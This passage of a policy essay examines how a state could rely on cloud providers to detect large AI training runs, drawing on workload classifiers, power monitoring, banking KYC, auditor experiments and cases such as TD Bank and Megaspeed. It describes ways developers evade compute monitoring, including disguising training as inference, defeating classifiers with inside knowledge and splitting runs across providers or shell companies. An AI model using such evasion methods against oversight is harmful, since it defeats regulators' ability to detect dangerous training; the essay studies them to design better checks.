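A false-positive rate of 3.06 percent may still be a nuisance. If it held for whole jobs, and a provider ran 10 training jobs among 1,000 others, the classifier would flag about 10 real cases and 31 false ones, so about three out of four alarms would be wrong. Lorvia could avoid most of the false alarms by having the provider classify only the jobs of customers who have rented enough chip-hours to matter.

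The researchers then tried to defeat their own classifier. In each of five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier on the results, producing 20 families of disguise in total. The original classifier, trained only on honest work, always missed one of the disguises. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had been trained on. A monitor also has to catch new disguises, so the researchers repeatedly left one family out of the training data and tested the classifier on that family. On average it caught about 95 percent of these, or 92 percent when attacks by someone who had studied how the classifier worked were included. On machines with several chips, which matter most for large models, it caught at least 99.6 percent.

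The worst result was 43 percent, for a family of disguises designed with inside knowledge of the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari compare this case to a developer infiltrating the government agency and stealing its software. Delegation would make such a leak easier, since each provider would hold a copy of the classifier and might favour one of its customers. Lorvia would have to restrict access to the classifier and retrain it often.

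Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason why hiding training should be hard. Learning from a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as processing it, so training uses about three times the energy for the same amount of text. A provider can't apply this ratio directly because it doesn't know how much text a customer has processed. The classifier therefore relies partly on patterns over time, which can change as developers change their methods.

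One such change is already under way, as developers now put much more effort and compute into the stage after a model's basic training (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and then learns from how well they scored, so inference alternates with training. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their training runs. The nearest equivalent is a family of disguises that diluted training with inference on a single chip. The classifier caught 87 percent of those when it hadn't seen the method before.

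The experiments were also much smaller than the training runs a treaty would cover. The researchers used eight chips in one machine, while a covered run might use 10,000, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. They expect larger runs to be easier to recognise because the chips have to communicate more. That seems likely, but nobody has tested it at full scale. The researchers also used only Nvidia hardware, whereas Google and Amazon run many of their own chips.

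### Measuring the electricity directly

Software readings are only as reliable as the software, so *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests whether an observer can recognise training from electricity alone. The researchers placed a probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The moment when training updates the model was especially easy to recognise. The researchers also disguised training in four ways in a further 680 recordings. For three of the disguises, a strengthened detector caught at least 99 percent of the training without having been trained on that method.

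A simple test by Rahman and Tajdari also supports measuring power separately. They ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer plugged into a cheap power meter. Some disguises kept the computer's main processor unusually busy, which showed up on the meter but not in the graphics chip's own readings. Excluding the graphics chip, the machine drew 180 to 230 watts during these disguised runs, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary computing.

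*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement to check a customer's declaration. The researchers record the declared work separately on the same chip and train a detector only on these recordings. The detector then looks for anything that differs from them, so it needs no examples of AI training or of attempts to disguise it. This would suit a state that already requires declarations. If a customer told Lorvia's provider that 4,000 chips were running a chatbot, the provider would need recordings only of that chatbot running.

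### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement. The ratings below are for the methods that matter most to a delegating state.

| Method | Rating, April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Ready now | Each provider sees only its own chips |
| Workload classification | Ready now if customers cooperate, otherwise near-term | Accuracy falls when a run spans several providers |
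| Power monitoring | Ready now for large clusters, near-term for recognising AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Inspecting the site | Ready now | Takes many people and is not continuous |
| KYC checks | Near-term | A refused customer can go elsewhere |
| Cryptographic proof of what a chip ran | Needs research | Doesn't yet cover large clusters |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |

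"Near-term" means that a method needs engineering but no new science. The rating for workload classification predates the tests on disguised training. Those tests support moving it closer to ready, at least for rented machines with a few chips. Counting operations inside the chip would enforce a threshold most directly, but the paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Until then, Lorvia would have to rely on what providers can already see.

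### A training run split among four providers

Better classifiers don't help a provider that sees only part of a run. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. At 989 trillion operations per second and 40 percent utilisation, the total is:

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is three times the EU's threshold of 10^25. But if four providers each supply 2,500 of the chips, each counts only about 7.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

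The warnings that Egan and Heim proposed would help a little. Each provider would reach 50 percent of the threshold on about day 59 and would never reach 80 percent. The run as a whole would have crossed the threshold on day 30, about a month before the first warning. If the developer used seven providers, none would reach even 50 percent.

Lorvia could tell providers to assume that every chip runs at full speed. Each of the four would then count 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and report the customer. This would cause more false alarms, since an ordinary customer at 40 percent utilisation would appear to cross the threshold after only 4 × 10^24 operations. A developer could still get around the rule by using more providers.

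How efficiently developers could train across several sites depends on how much the sites have to communicate. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a huge run spread over 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable is technically feasible. Nobody could build such a network discreetly. Training over the ordinary internet would be easier to hide, and according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, many proposals for monitoring AI depend on models trained that way staying far behind the leading ones. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters at ordinary internet speeds. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that methods needing less communication make it much more feasible to split a run between providers, though it is uncertain how often anyone will try.

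Heim and colleagues were less worried, because a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If a government sets its threshold just above existing models, a developer would have to split the next one across more than ten providers to hide it, and few companies rent out chips on that scale. The argument holds for a threshold at the frontier, but not for a treaty that forbids runs above 10^24, because many companies could supply a tenth of that.

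Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that realistic methods could catch developers who split or modify their work to avoid regulation. Rahman and Tajdari add that catching them depends on every provider recognising training on its own machines. Providers could also monitor how much data a customer's chips exchange with outside addresses, but they would have to share information with each other to learn who was using those addresses.

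Competing cloud providers have good reasons not to share their customer lists, because the lists are valuable and competition law may forbid it. Heim and Egan suggest a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets companies find the names that appear on all their lists without revealing the others. It would work only if every provider took part and recorded the customer under the same identity, such as a tax number. A developer using a different shell company at each provider would not appear as a match unless the providers had traced the shells to the same owner.

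No single provider can therefore be responsible for adding up reports across providers, because it can't force its rivals to report and may depend on the customer's business. Sending reports only from companies to a government also avoids most of the problem with competition law. But if only one of the four providers is in Lorvia, the Lorvian government sees no more than that provider does. The members of an agreement would need a common office to collect the figures, or at least a duty to exchange them.

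### Where the provider sees little or nothing

A company that trains on its own chips has no outside provider to watch it. It also controls the software that reports what the chips are doing, so it could alter the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such an owner would require hardware that prevents tampering, a secure channel for sending the readings, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for signals that are still useful without these guarantees. They measure how quickly a chip computes and reaches its memory, since both change when the chip is busy with other work. This gives statistical hints that a chip is in use, but it is not yet a way to measure a training run.

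Readings from a probe on the power supply are harder to fake, but an inspector with a legal right of entry has to install the probe and make sure it stays in place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that classifying chip activity from signals such as power would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state. Lorvia's potential opponent is somewhere between such a state and an ordinary customer, since a foreign provider may hide a run on its home government's orders.

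Scher and Thiergart preferred a method that makes training impractical. An inspector would group chips into units of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each unit and slow ones leading out of it. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to users but not the updates that large-scale training requires. Lorvia's officials could check the cables once and then watch for changes, which takes far less expertise than reading telemetry. This method would work only as long as training across slow connections remained inefficient.

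Bare-metal rental lies between owning chips and using an ordinary cloud service. The customer rents a whole machine and installs its own operating system. Rahman and Tajdari's results for cloud customers depend on the provider controlling the operating system, so they don't apply directly to bare-metal rental. The provider still has billing records and can measure network traffic and each rack's power draw, but it may have to rely on the customer to report the chips' own readings.

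When a provider rents chips to a reseller, it can't see who the reseller's customers are. If a reseller rents 3,000 chips for a hundred small customers, the provider may mistake them for one large customer and raise a false alarm. If one developer rents from three resellers, the provider may count it as three customers. Egan and Heim's rule about subletting would help only if resellers had to keep the same records as providers and pass them on.

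Some customers also use confidential computing, which encrypts their work so that even the provider can't read it. Encryption doesn't hide the number of chips or the hours, so compute accounting still works, but it prevents anyone from inspecting the code when other signals are unclear. In principle the same technology could help the monitor, because a chip can issue a cryptographic statement about what it ran without revealing anything else. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this was not yet ready for runs on hundreds or thousands of chips.

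Providers that train their own models can see everything, but would be reporting on themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and a provider within the same company have a reason to collude, and suggest protecting whistleblowers or having the regulator inspect the company directly.

### The privacy objection

Cloud companies sell privacy to customers that include businesses with valuable secrets. Egan and Heim expected industry to react strongly if a government made providers inspect customers' work. Customers might also move to countries with fewer rules, which would hurt a small state that had worked hard to attract data centres.

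The usual reply is that a provider can monitor training without looking inside the customer's workload. The provider already records chip-hours for billing and knows the cluster's layout from the customer's order. Rahman and Tajdari's readings contain no code, training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they were enough to recognise most training. Usage metadata may well be enough to tell whether a customer has exceeded a threshold.

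The reply is weaker for detailed measurements, because metadata can reveal secrets too. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which other researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. A probe that samples the current ten million times a second might therefore expose secrets that one reading a second would not. Lorvia could reduce the risk by having the equipment analyse the signal on site, report only the result, and then delete the recording.

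Usage metadata also does not identify the customer, and most of the personal information comes from the identity checks. Egan and Heim's list includes the birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers of a customer's owners and key staff. Privacy law may limit how a provider can use such information or send it abroad. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. For a company in an allied country, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider report to that country's government, which could then share what was necessary. Under a treaty, Lorvia could keep the owners' personal details in the country and send its partners only the company's name, registration number and total compute.

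## How customer checks have worked in banks, chip sales and the cloud

For decades, governments have required some companies to check their own customers, mostly in banking. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, trace KYC rules for cloud companies to banks' duty to vet customers and report suspicious transactions. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department drafted a rule that would require American cloud providers to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to identify those customers' ultimate owners. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, including those who rented through a reseller. Allison and Triolo doubt that providers could verify all of this. Providers would probably have to take a customer's word for details such as how it tests its models for safety.

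### What banks do

An American bank must identify each new customer and, if the customer is a company, usually anyone who owns 25 percent or more of it. The bank must then monitor the account for as long as it is open. If a transaction of $5,000 or more looks suspicious, the bank normally has 30 days to send a suspicious-activity report to FinCEN, the financial-crime bureau of the US Treasury. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects the bank from lawsuits over it.

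Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, by FinCEN's count, or more than 12,000 a day. Investigators ask the bank about very few of them. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, published a survey of 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million software alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank that kept count, law enforcement asked about 4 percent of its reports. If that share held for all 19, there was one follow-up for roughly every 600 alerts.

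The 4 percent figure comes from an industry that wants lighter duties, and it understates how much investigators use the reports, because they can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law-enforcement agencies and estimated in 2020 that 72 percent had used banks' reports in their investigations. Both figures can be right, because many investigators search the database but most of the reports in it lead nowhere.

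### Crying wolf

Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains why banks report so much. In his model, the bank knows how suspicious each transaction is, while the government sees only the reports and has to choose which to investigate. The government fines the bank when it discovers money laundering that the bank didn't report. A moderate fine makes the bank monitor its transactions. As the fine rises, the bank starts to report transactions it thinks are probably innocent, and eventually it reports everything. The bank then can't be fined for failing to report, but its reports no longer show which transactions it finds suspicious, so the government learns as little as if the bank had reported nothing.

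A simplified version shows how quickly this happens. Let q be the probability that a customer is breaking the law, d the chance that an unreported violation later comes to light, F the fine, and c the cost of filing a report. A bank that cares only about money files a report when:

q × d × F > c

Suppose a report costs the bank $500, the fine is $1 million and d is 10 percent. The bank then reports every customer it considers more than 0.5 percent likely to be guilty. If the fine rises to $20 million, the cutoff falls to 0.025 percent, or one in 4,000, and the bank would report almost anyone. Takáts recommends lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. With the $20 million fine, a $9,500 fee would bring the cutoff back to 0.5 percent.

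Large penalties help to stop a monitor from hiding a training run that it has found, but if Lorvia also applied them to runs that the monitor simply missed, its four officials would receive more reports than they could handle. Lorvia would do better to reserve the large penalties for concealment and set much smaller fines for honest misses, although a dishonest provider will always claim that it missed the run.

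Over-reporting matters more if the training threshold is low. The officials could read every report at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even if most of the customers were innocent, but at 10^22 they would face the same problem as FinCEN with a far smaller staff.

### TD Bank

Heavy fines haven't made every bank monitor its customers properly. In October 2024 TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and failing to maintain a proper monitoring programme. It agreed to pay about $3 billion in total. According to the US Justice Department, the bank's software left about 92 percent of its transaction volume, some $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Managers kept the compliance budget flat while the bank grew and barely changed the monitoring system in eight years, despite repeated warnings about it from regulators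 and the bank's own auditors.

Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. The organiser of one, which accounted for more than $470 million, gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 he moved. The gift cards are a good example of Tirole's secret rewards, but bribery played no part in most of the failure. The bank had saved money by not looking for suspicious transactions, and it could truthfully say that its software had raised no alarm.

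A cloud provider could neglect its monitoring in the same way. A workload classifier that nobody retrains will keep producing clean reports as developers change their methods. Lorvia would therefore need to know what share of each provider's chips the classifier covers and when the provider last updated it. Officials can ask both questions without being able to read telemetry. Acting on the answers is harder, since TD Bank's regulators had known about its weaknesses for years.

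### Leaving risky countries

Banks can also avoid fines by no longer serving customers who might cause trouble. This has hurt small countries in particular, because their banks depend on correspondent banks, usually large foreign ones, to handle payments in dollars and euros. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found that the number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, though the value of payments grew. The banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. Low profits also played a part, so fines don't explain the whole decline, but expensive checks on each client make a small market easier to give up.

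For Lorvia, the equivalent would be a hyperscaler closing its data centre, or no longer renting large clusters to local start-ups and universities. A data centre is harder to abandon than a payment account, because the company has already paid for the building. The risk is greater for states hoping to attract a data centre.

### Deterrence and records

Defenders of bank checks usually argue that the checks have benefits that a count of useful reports leaves out. Criminals who can't open an account have to pay for shell companies, couriers or corrupt employees, and some presumably give up. Banks also have to keep their records for years, so investigators who learn of a crime from another source can trace the money. The US tax agency's criminal investigators said in 2023 that the main suspect appeared in a report filed under the bank-secrecy law in more than 80 percent of the cases they had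 recently recommended for prosecution. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because firms also file more than 20 million routine reports on large cash transactions each year, and a suspect's name may be in the database without having helped anyone find him.

Records would be at least as useful for AI training. If a whistleblower told Lorvia that a company had trained an illegal model two years earlier, old billing data could show who rented the chips and for how long. If the agreement requires training runs to be reported, the state can still correct its report and punish the developer. A late discovery is less useful under a ban, because the model already exists and the developer may have copied it.

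### Relying on another company's check

Banks often let a third party, such as a broker or a bank abroad, identify a customer. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, says in its Recommendation 17 that countries may allow a bank to rely on a third party to identify the customer and the beneficial owner and to establish the purpose of the relationship. The bank must obtain that information immediately. It must also be satisfied that it can get copies of the documents on request without delay, and that an authority supervises the third party for these duties. Countries should consider the risks of the place where the third party is based. The bank remains ultimately responsible for the checks.

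A bank may let a broker establish who a customer is, but ongoing monitoring of the account is not on the list of tasks it may hand over, so the bank must still do that itself.

The rule would suit cloud resellers with little change. A provider could accept a reseller's identity checks if it received the names at once and somebody supervised the reseller, but it would have to keep monitoring the chips itself. The rule fits a delegating state less well, because the provider has the usage data and Lorvia does not. Lorvia could still adopt the condition about information, by requiring each large customer's name and chip-hours from the first day. It could then change monitors or question a report. If the provider only promises to produce the records when asked, Lorvia won't find out whether it kept them until something has gone wrong.

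Allison and Triolo suggest a smaller role for cloud providers under a multilateral arrangement. Developers would report their training runs to their national governments, and providers would only confirm that they had. Providers would not have to make most of the judgements that banks make badly, but the arrangement would work only for developers whose governments had joined.

### Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed

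Since October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has had to find out where its products go. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* explains that this is difficult because Nvidia sells most of its chips through distributors and server makers, and individual chips are hard to trace once they are inside complete systems. The best-documented test of Nvidia's checks involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that grew out of a Chinese gaming business.

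Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia in less than three years. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) relays Bloomberg's finding that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, far more than appeared to be running in its known data centres. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed moved chips to China without a licence and whether it is in practice a Chinese company.

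A senator said at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the senators. Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported finding no evidence of diversion. Some of the equipment was still in boxes, and Nvidia's chief lawyer stopped shipments when he learned that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of those boxes. Nvidia says its ban on sales to Megaspeed began in June 2025.

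Bloomberg's later reporting, summarised in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), raises doubts about both the ban and the checks. Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the ban. That same month, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December, it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. Nvidia had also given US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. It had told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on that discrepancy.

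None of this proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put the company and six others on its Entity List, so they need a licence for American technology and will probably not get one. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the department cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. The department did not say in its rule that a diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). American and Singaporean officials had inspected Megaspeed together in June 2025. Singapore also investigated a former Megaspeed chief executive and released her because it found no basis for prosecution. Its prime minister said it is still examining whether the company broke Singaporean law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating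 Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

Huang's own statements about Megaspeed have become more careful. On 1 December 2026 he told two House committees in writing that the company "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Two days later, his statement to the Senate said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026) noted the change in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*. A finding of diversion would not contradict the second statement. Lorvia should be wary of the same ambiguity in a provider's certificate. "We found no undeclared training" may mean that the provider examined every large customer, or that it had no particular reason to doubt them. A useful certificate would list the sites and customers the provider examined, and what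 it did not examine.

The error in Nvidia's count matters even if every chip is found in a Malaysian warehouse. If the 50,000 uncounted chips were only as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, well above the highest thresholds that governments have used. The gap could have arisen without anyone lying, because Nvidia was counting sales that other companies had made, much as a cloud provider would be counting its resellers' customers.

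Its position also gave Nvidia a conflict of interest, whether or not that affected the visits. In the earlier example, Lorvia's auditor lost $200,000 in business by reporting honestly, whereas Megaspeed had imported goods worth $4.6 billion. Still, the check partly worked, since Nvidia says that it stopped shipping when the customer wouldn't open its boxes. But the imports in November show that one seller's refusal may achieve little when the goods pass through several hands. Trade records show that the chips arrived, but not who sold them or whether they had left Nvidia before the ban.

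Even a perfect inventory of the chips would not have shown what they were doing or who was training on them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies could legally rent American chips in Malaysia or Singapore until a US rule of November 2026 required licences for large data centres serving Chinese companies.

Journalists found the evidence by comparing imports in Malaysia's own trade records with the size of the known data centres. This is more encouraging for a small state like Lorvia, whose customs office could make the same comparison without any engineers. Nvidia or a cloud provider could supply a second count, and officials could send an auditor wherever the two counts differed widely.

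Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census may well be accurate, but a government would have reason to repeat part of the count because the company under suspicion hired the firm leading it.

There are other suspected routes besides Megaspeed. A June 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee lists cases in which US prosecutors alleged that defendants diverted $510 million worth of servers and exported or tried to export $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Huang told the committee in December that he believed smuggling was going on (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted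 with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

A cloud provider knows much more about its customers' daily activity than a chip maker does. In 2025 Microsoft investigated whether a customer was breaking its rules, and published an account of the investigation.

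On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit this. After earlier press reports, the company had investigated a different allegation about the Israeli military's use of its products, and said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review of the new allegation by an outside law firm, Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm.

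The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the customer's files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. He said the records supported elements of the *Guardian*'s report. They showed, for instance, how much Azure storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands, and that it was using AI services. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

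Microsoft had those business records all along, but it lacked a reason to examine them and an explanation of what the stored data were. The check therefore depended on people outside the company talking to the *Guardian*. Smith acknowledged that these sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

Microsoft's cutoff also came late, as the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to *Guardian* reporting in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. If the sources were right, the case is an example of Kraakman's problem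 that a refused customer can go elsewhere.

The shutdown came 50 days after the article. A developer with 32,500 H100s would need only about nine days to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. The trained model would also be much easier to move than an archive of phone calls. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes in a common format and fits on a cheap portable drive. Cutting off a customer after an inquiry like Microsoft's would therefore punish the developer without stopping the training. To stop it, the provider would have to act on an automatic warning during the run.

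The comparison is unfair to cloud providers in one respect, because they can count chip-hours without seeing any content, just as Microsoft's records showed how much storage the customer was using. The case is therefore mainly evidence against asking a provider to enforce rules about the purpose of a customer's work. A treaty that exempted medical research would contain such a rule, because two training runs of the same size would need different treatment if only one was for medical research.

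The mix of countries is also fairly similar to Lorvia's situation, with data in the Netherlands, an American provider and a customer that belonged to a third government. The provider decided what counted as a violation, investigated it with a law firm it had hired, and chose which services to end. It was entitled to do so because it was enforcing its own contract. A host state that relied on such a process to meet a treaty duty would need the provider to tell it when an inquiry began, and would need the power to preserve the records before the customer left.

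### Why the failure rate is unknown

Known cases show a good deal about how customer checks fail. TD Bank didn't monitor most of its transactions, Nvidia lost count of chips that its partners had sold, and Microsoft lacked information that was in its customer's files. But these cases show almost nothing about how often checks fail. If a regulator knows of three violations that a provider missed, the provider may have caught one other or 300 others. Newspapers also don't report on developers who give up after reading the identity form. The failures that become public don't represent the rest, since journalists are more likely to investigate a multibillion-dollar chip buyer or an army than a small company with 200 rented chips.

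The public record omits undiscovered violations as well as successes, so the published cases do not necessarily make customer checks look worse than they are.

Researchers can measure how often customer checks fail by posing as suspicious customers. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies. They sent more than 7,000 emails to firms in over 180 countries that form companies for clients. International standards required these firms to ask for identity documents. Of the firms that replied, almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in the United States and other rich countries.

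The result matters for cloud checks because a developer who wants to pose as several customers needs this kind of company. Lorvia could copy the method, which would cost far less than a test run through a front company. Its officials could apply to every provider and reseller in the country for a large cluster, using the name of a company with no visible owner, and withdraw each application before paying for any chips. A few dozen applications would test only the identity check, but a provider might suspect that some of its most unusual applicants were officials, which would give it a reason to check the next one.

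## Experiments and statistical studies of third-party auditors

To test an auditor, a researcher has to know what the auditor should have found. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists had a second team measure factories' pollution soon after the auditors had visited. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which is the strongest evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked makes them more honest.

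### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996. Each year, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state pollution board. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the factory chose and paid its auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

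The researchers worked with the pollution board on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They randomly placed 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. Each factory under the new rules had to use an auditor whom the researchers chose at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit, measuring the same pollutants in the same places.

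In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, which they judged by comparing the auditors' readings with the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors. For particulate matter, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the legal limit, but 59 percent of the back-checks exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. An auditor who had not taken a sample might well invent a number in that range, since it passes without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors'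 readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them. Auditors still reported 39 percent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories assigned to it by lottery than at factories that had hired it. So the new rules changed how firms behaved, rather than only attracting more honest firms. The result also bears on professional standards, which the earlier inequality left out. Gujarat's auditors had qualifications and could lose their licences, but that was not enough to keep them honest while the factories chose and paid them.

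About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. The dirtiest factories accounted for almost all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because factories responded to honest audits mainly when they expected the board to penalize them. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases when its own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

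A developer in Lorvia's largest data centre might not expect Lorvia to penalize it for a violation, because closing the site would do Lorvia too much harm. In that case, an honest audit would give Lorvia's treaty partners accurate information without changing what the developer did. Lorvia would need a penalty it was willing to use, such as fining the developer or ordering the data centre to cut off one customer.

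### Why the remedies need each other

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, but they did find some clues. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, although they had not randomised that change separately. At factories under the old rules, auditors also seemed to report more accurately if back-checkers had recently visited one of their clients.

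The researchers argue that higher fees, back-checks and random assignment would each be weak alone. An auditor who receives a higher fee but expects no back-check can keep the extra money without doing more work. Back-checks do less if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings in customers. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover its cost.

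New York State fixed the price of vehicle emissions tests but let drivers choose the testing station. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 licensed stations. The price was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not undercut each other, but drivers could go wherever they expected to pass. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the following year, and a garage could lose repair work worth far more than the test.

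The researchers compared stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Of all cars tested, 93 percent passed. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by slightly less than a tenth of a percentage point, so stations passed roughly one more of every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times that effect, and pass rates kept rising with each additional rival up to about the sixth.

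The study was observational, so areas with many stations could differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. But some of the other results are hard to explain without competition. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, for which the testing rules made it easier to hide a fault by clearing the car's computer. Newly opened stations, which needed customers most, responded at least three times as strongly as established ones.

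New York also supervised its inspectors. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 overt and covert audits of stations and revoked or suspended 175 licences.

These results count against Hadfield and Clark's proposal to let developers choose among licensed monitors. A government would have far fewer monitors to supervise than New York had garages, but the first few competitors had the largest effect in New York, so monitors in a small market would not necessarily be strict.

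### Who pays, and who has been there before

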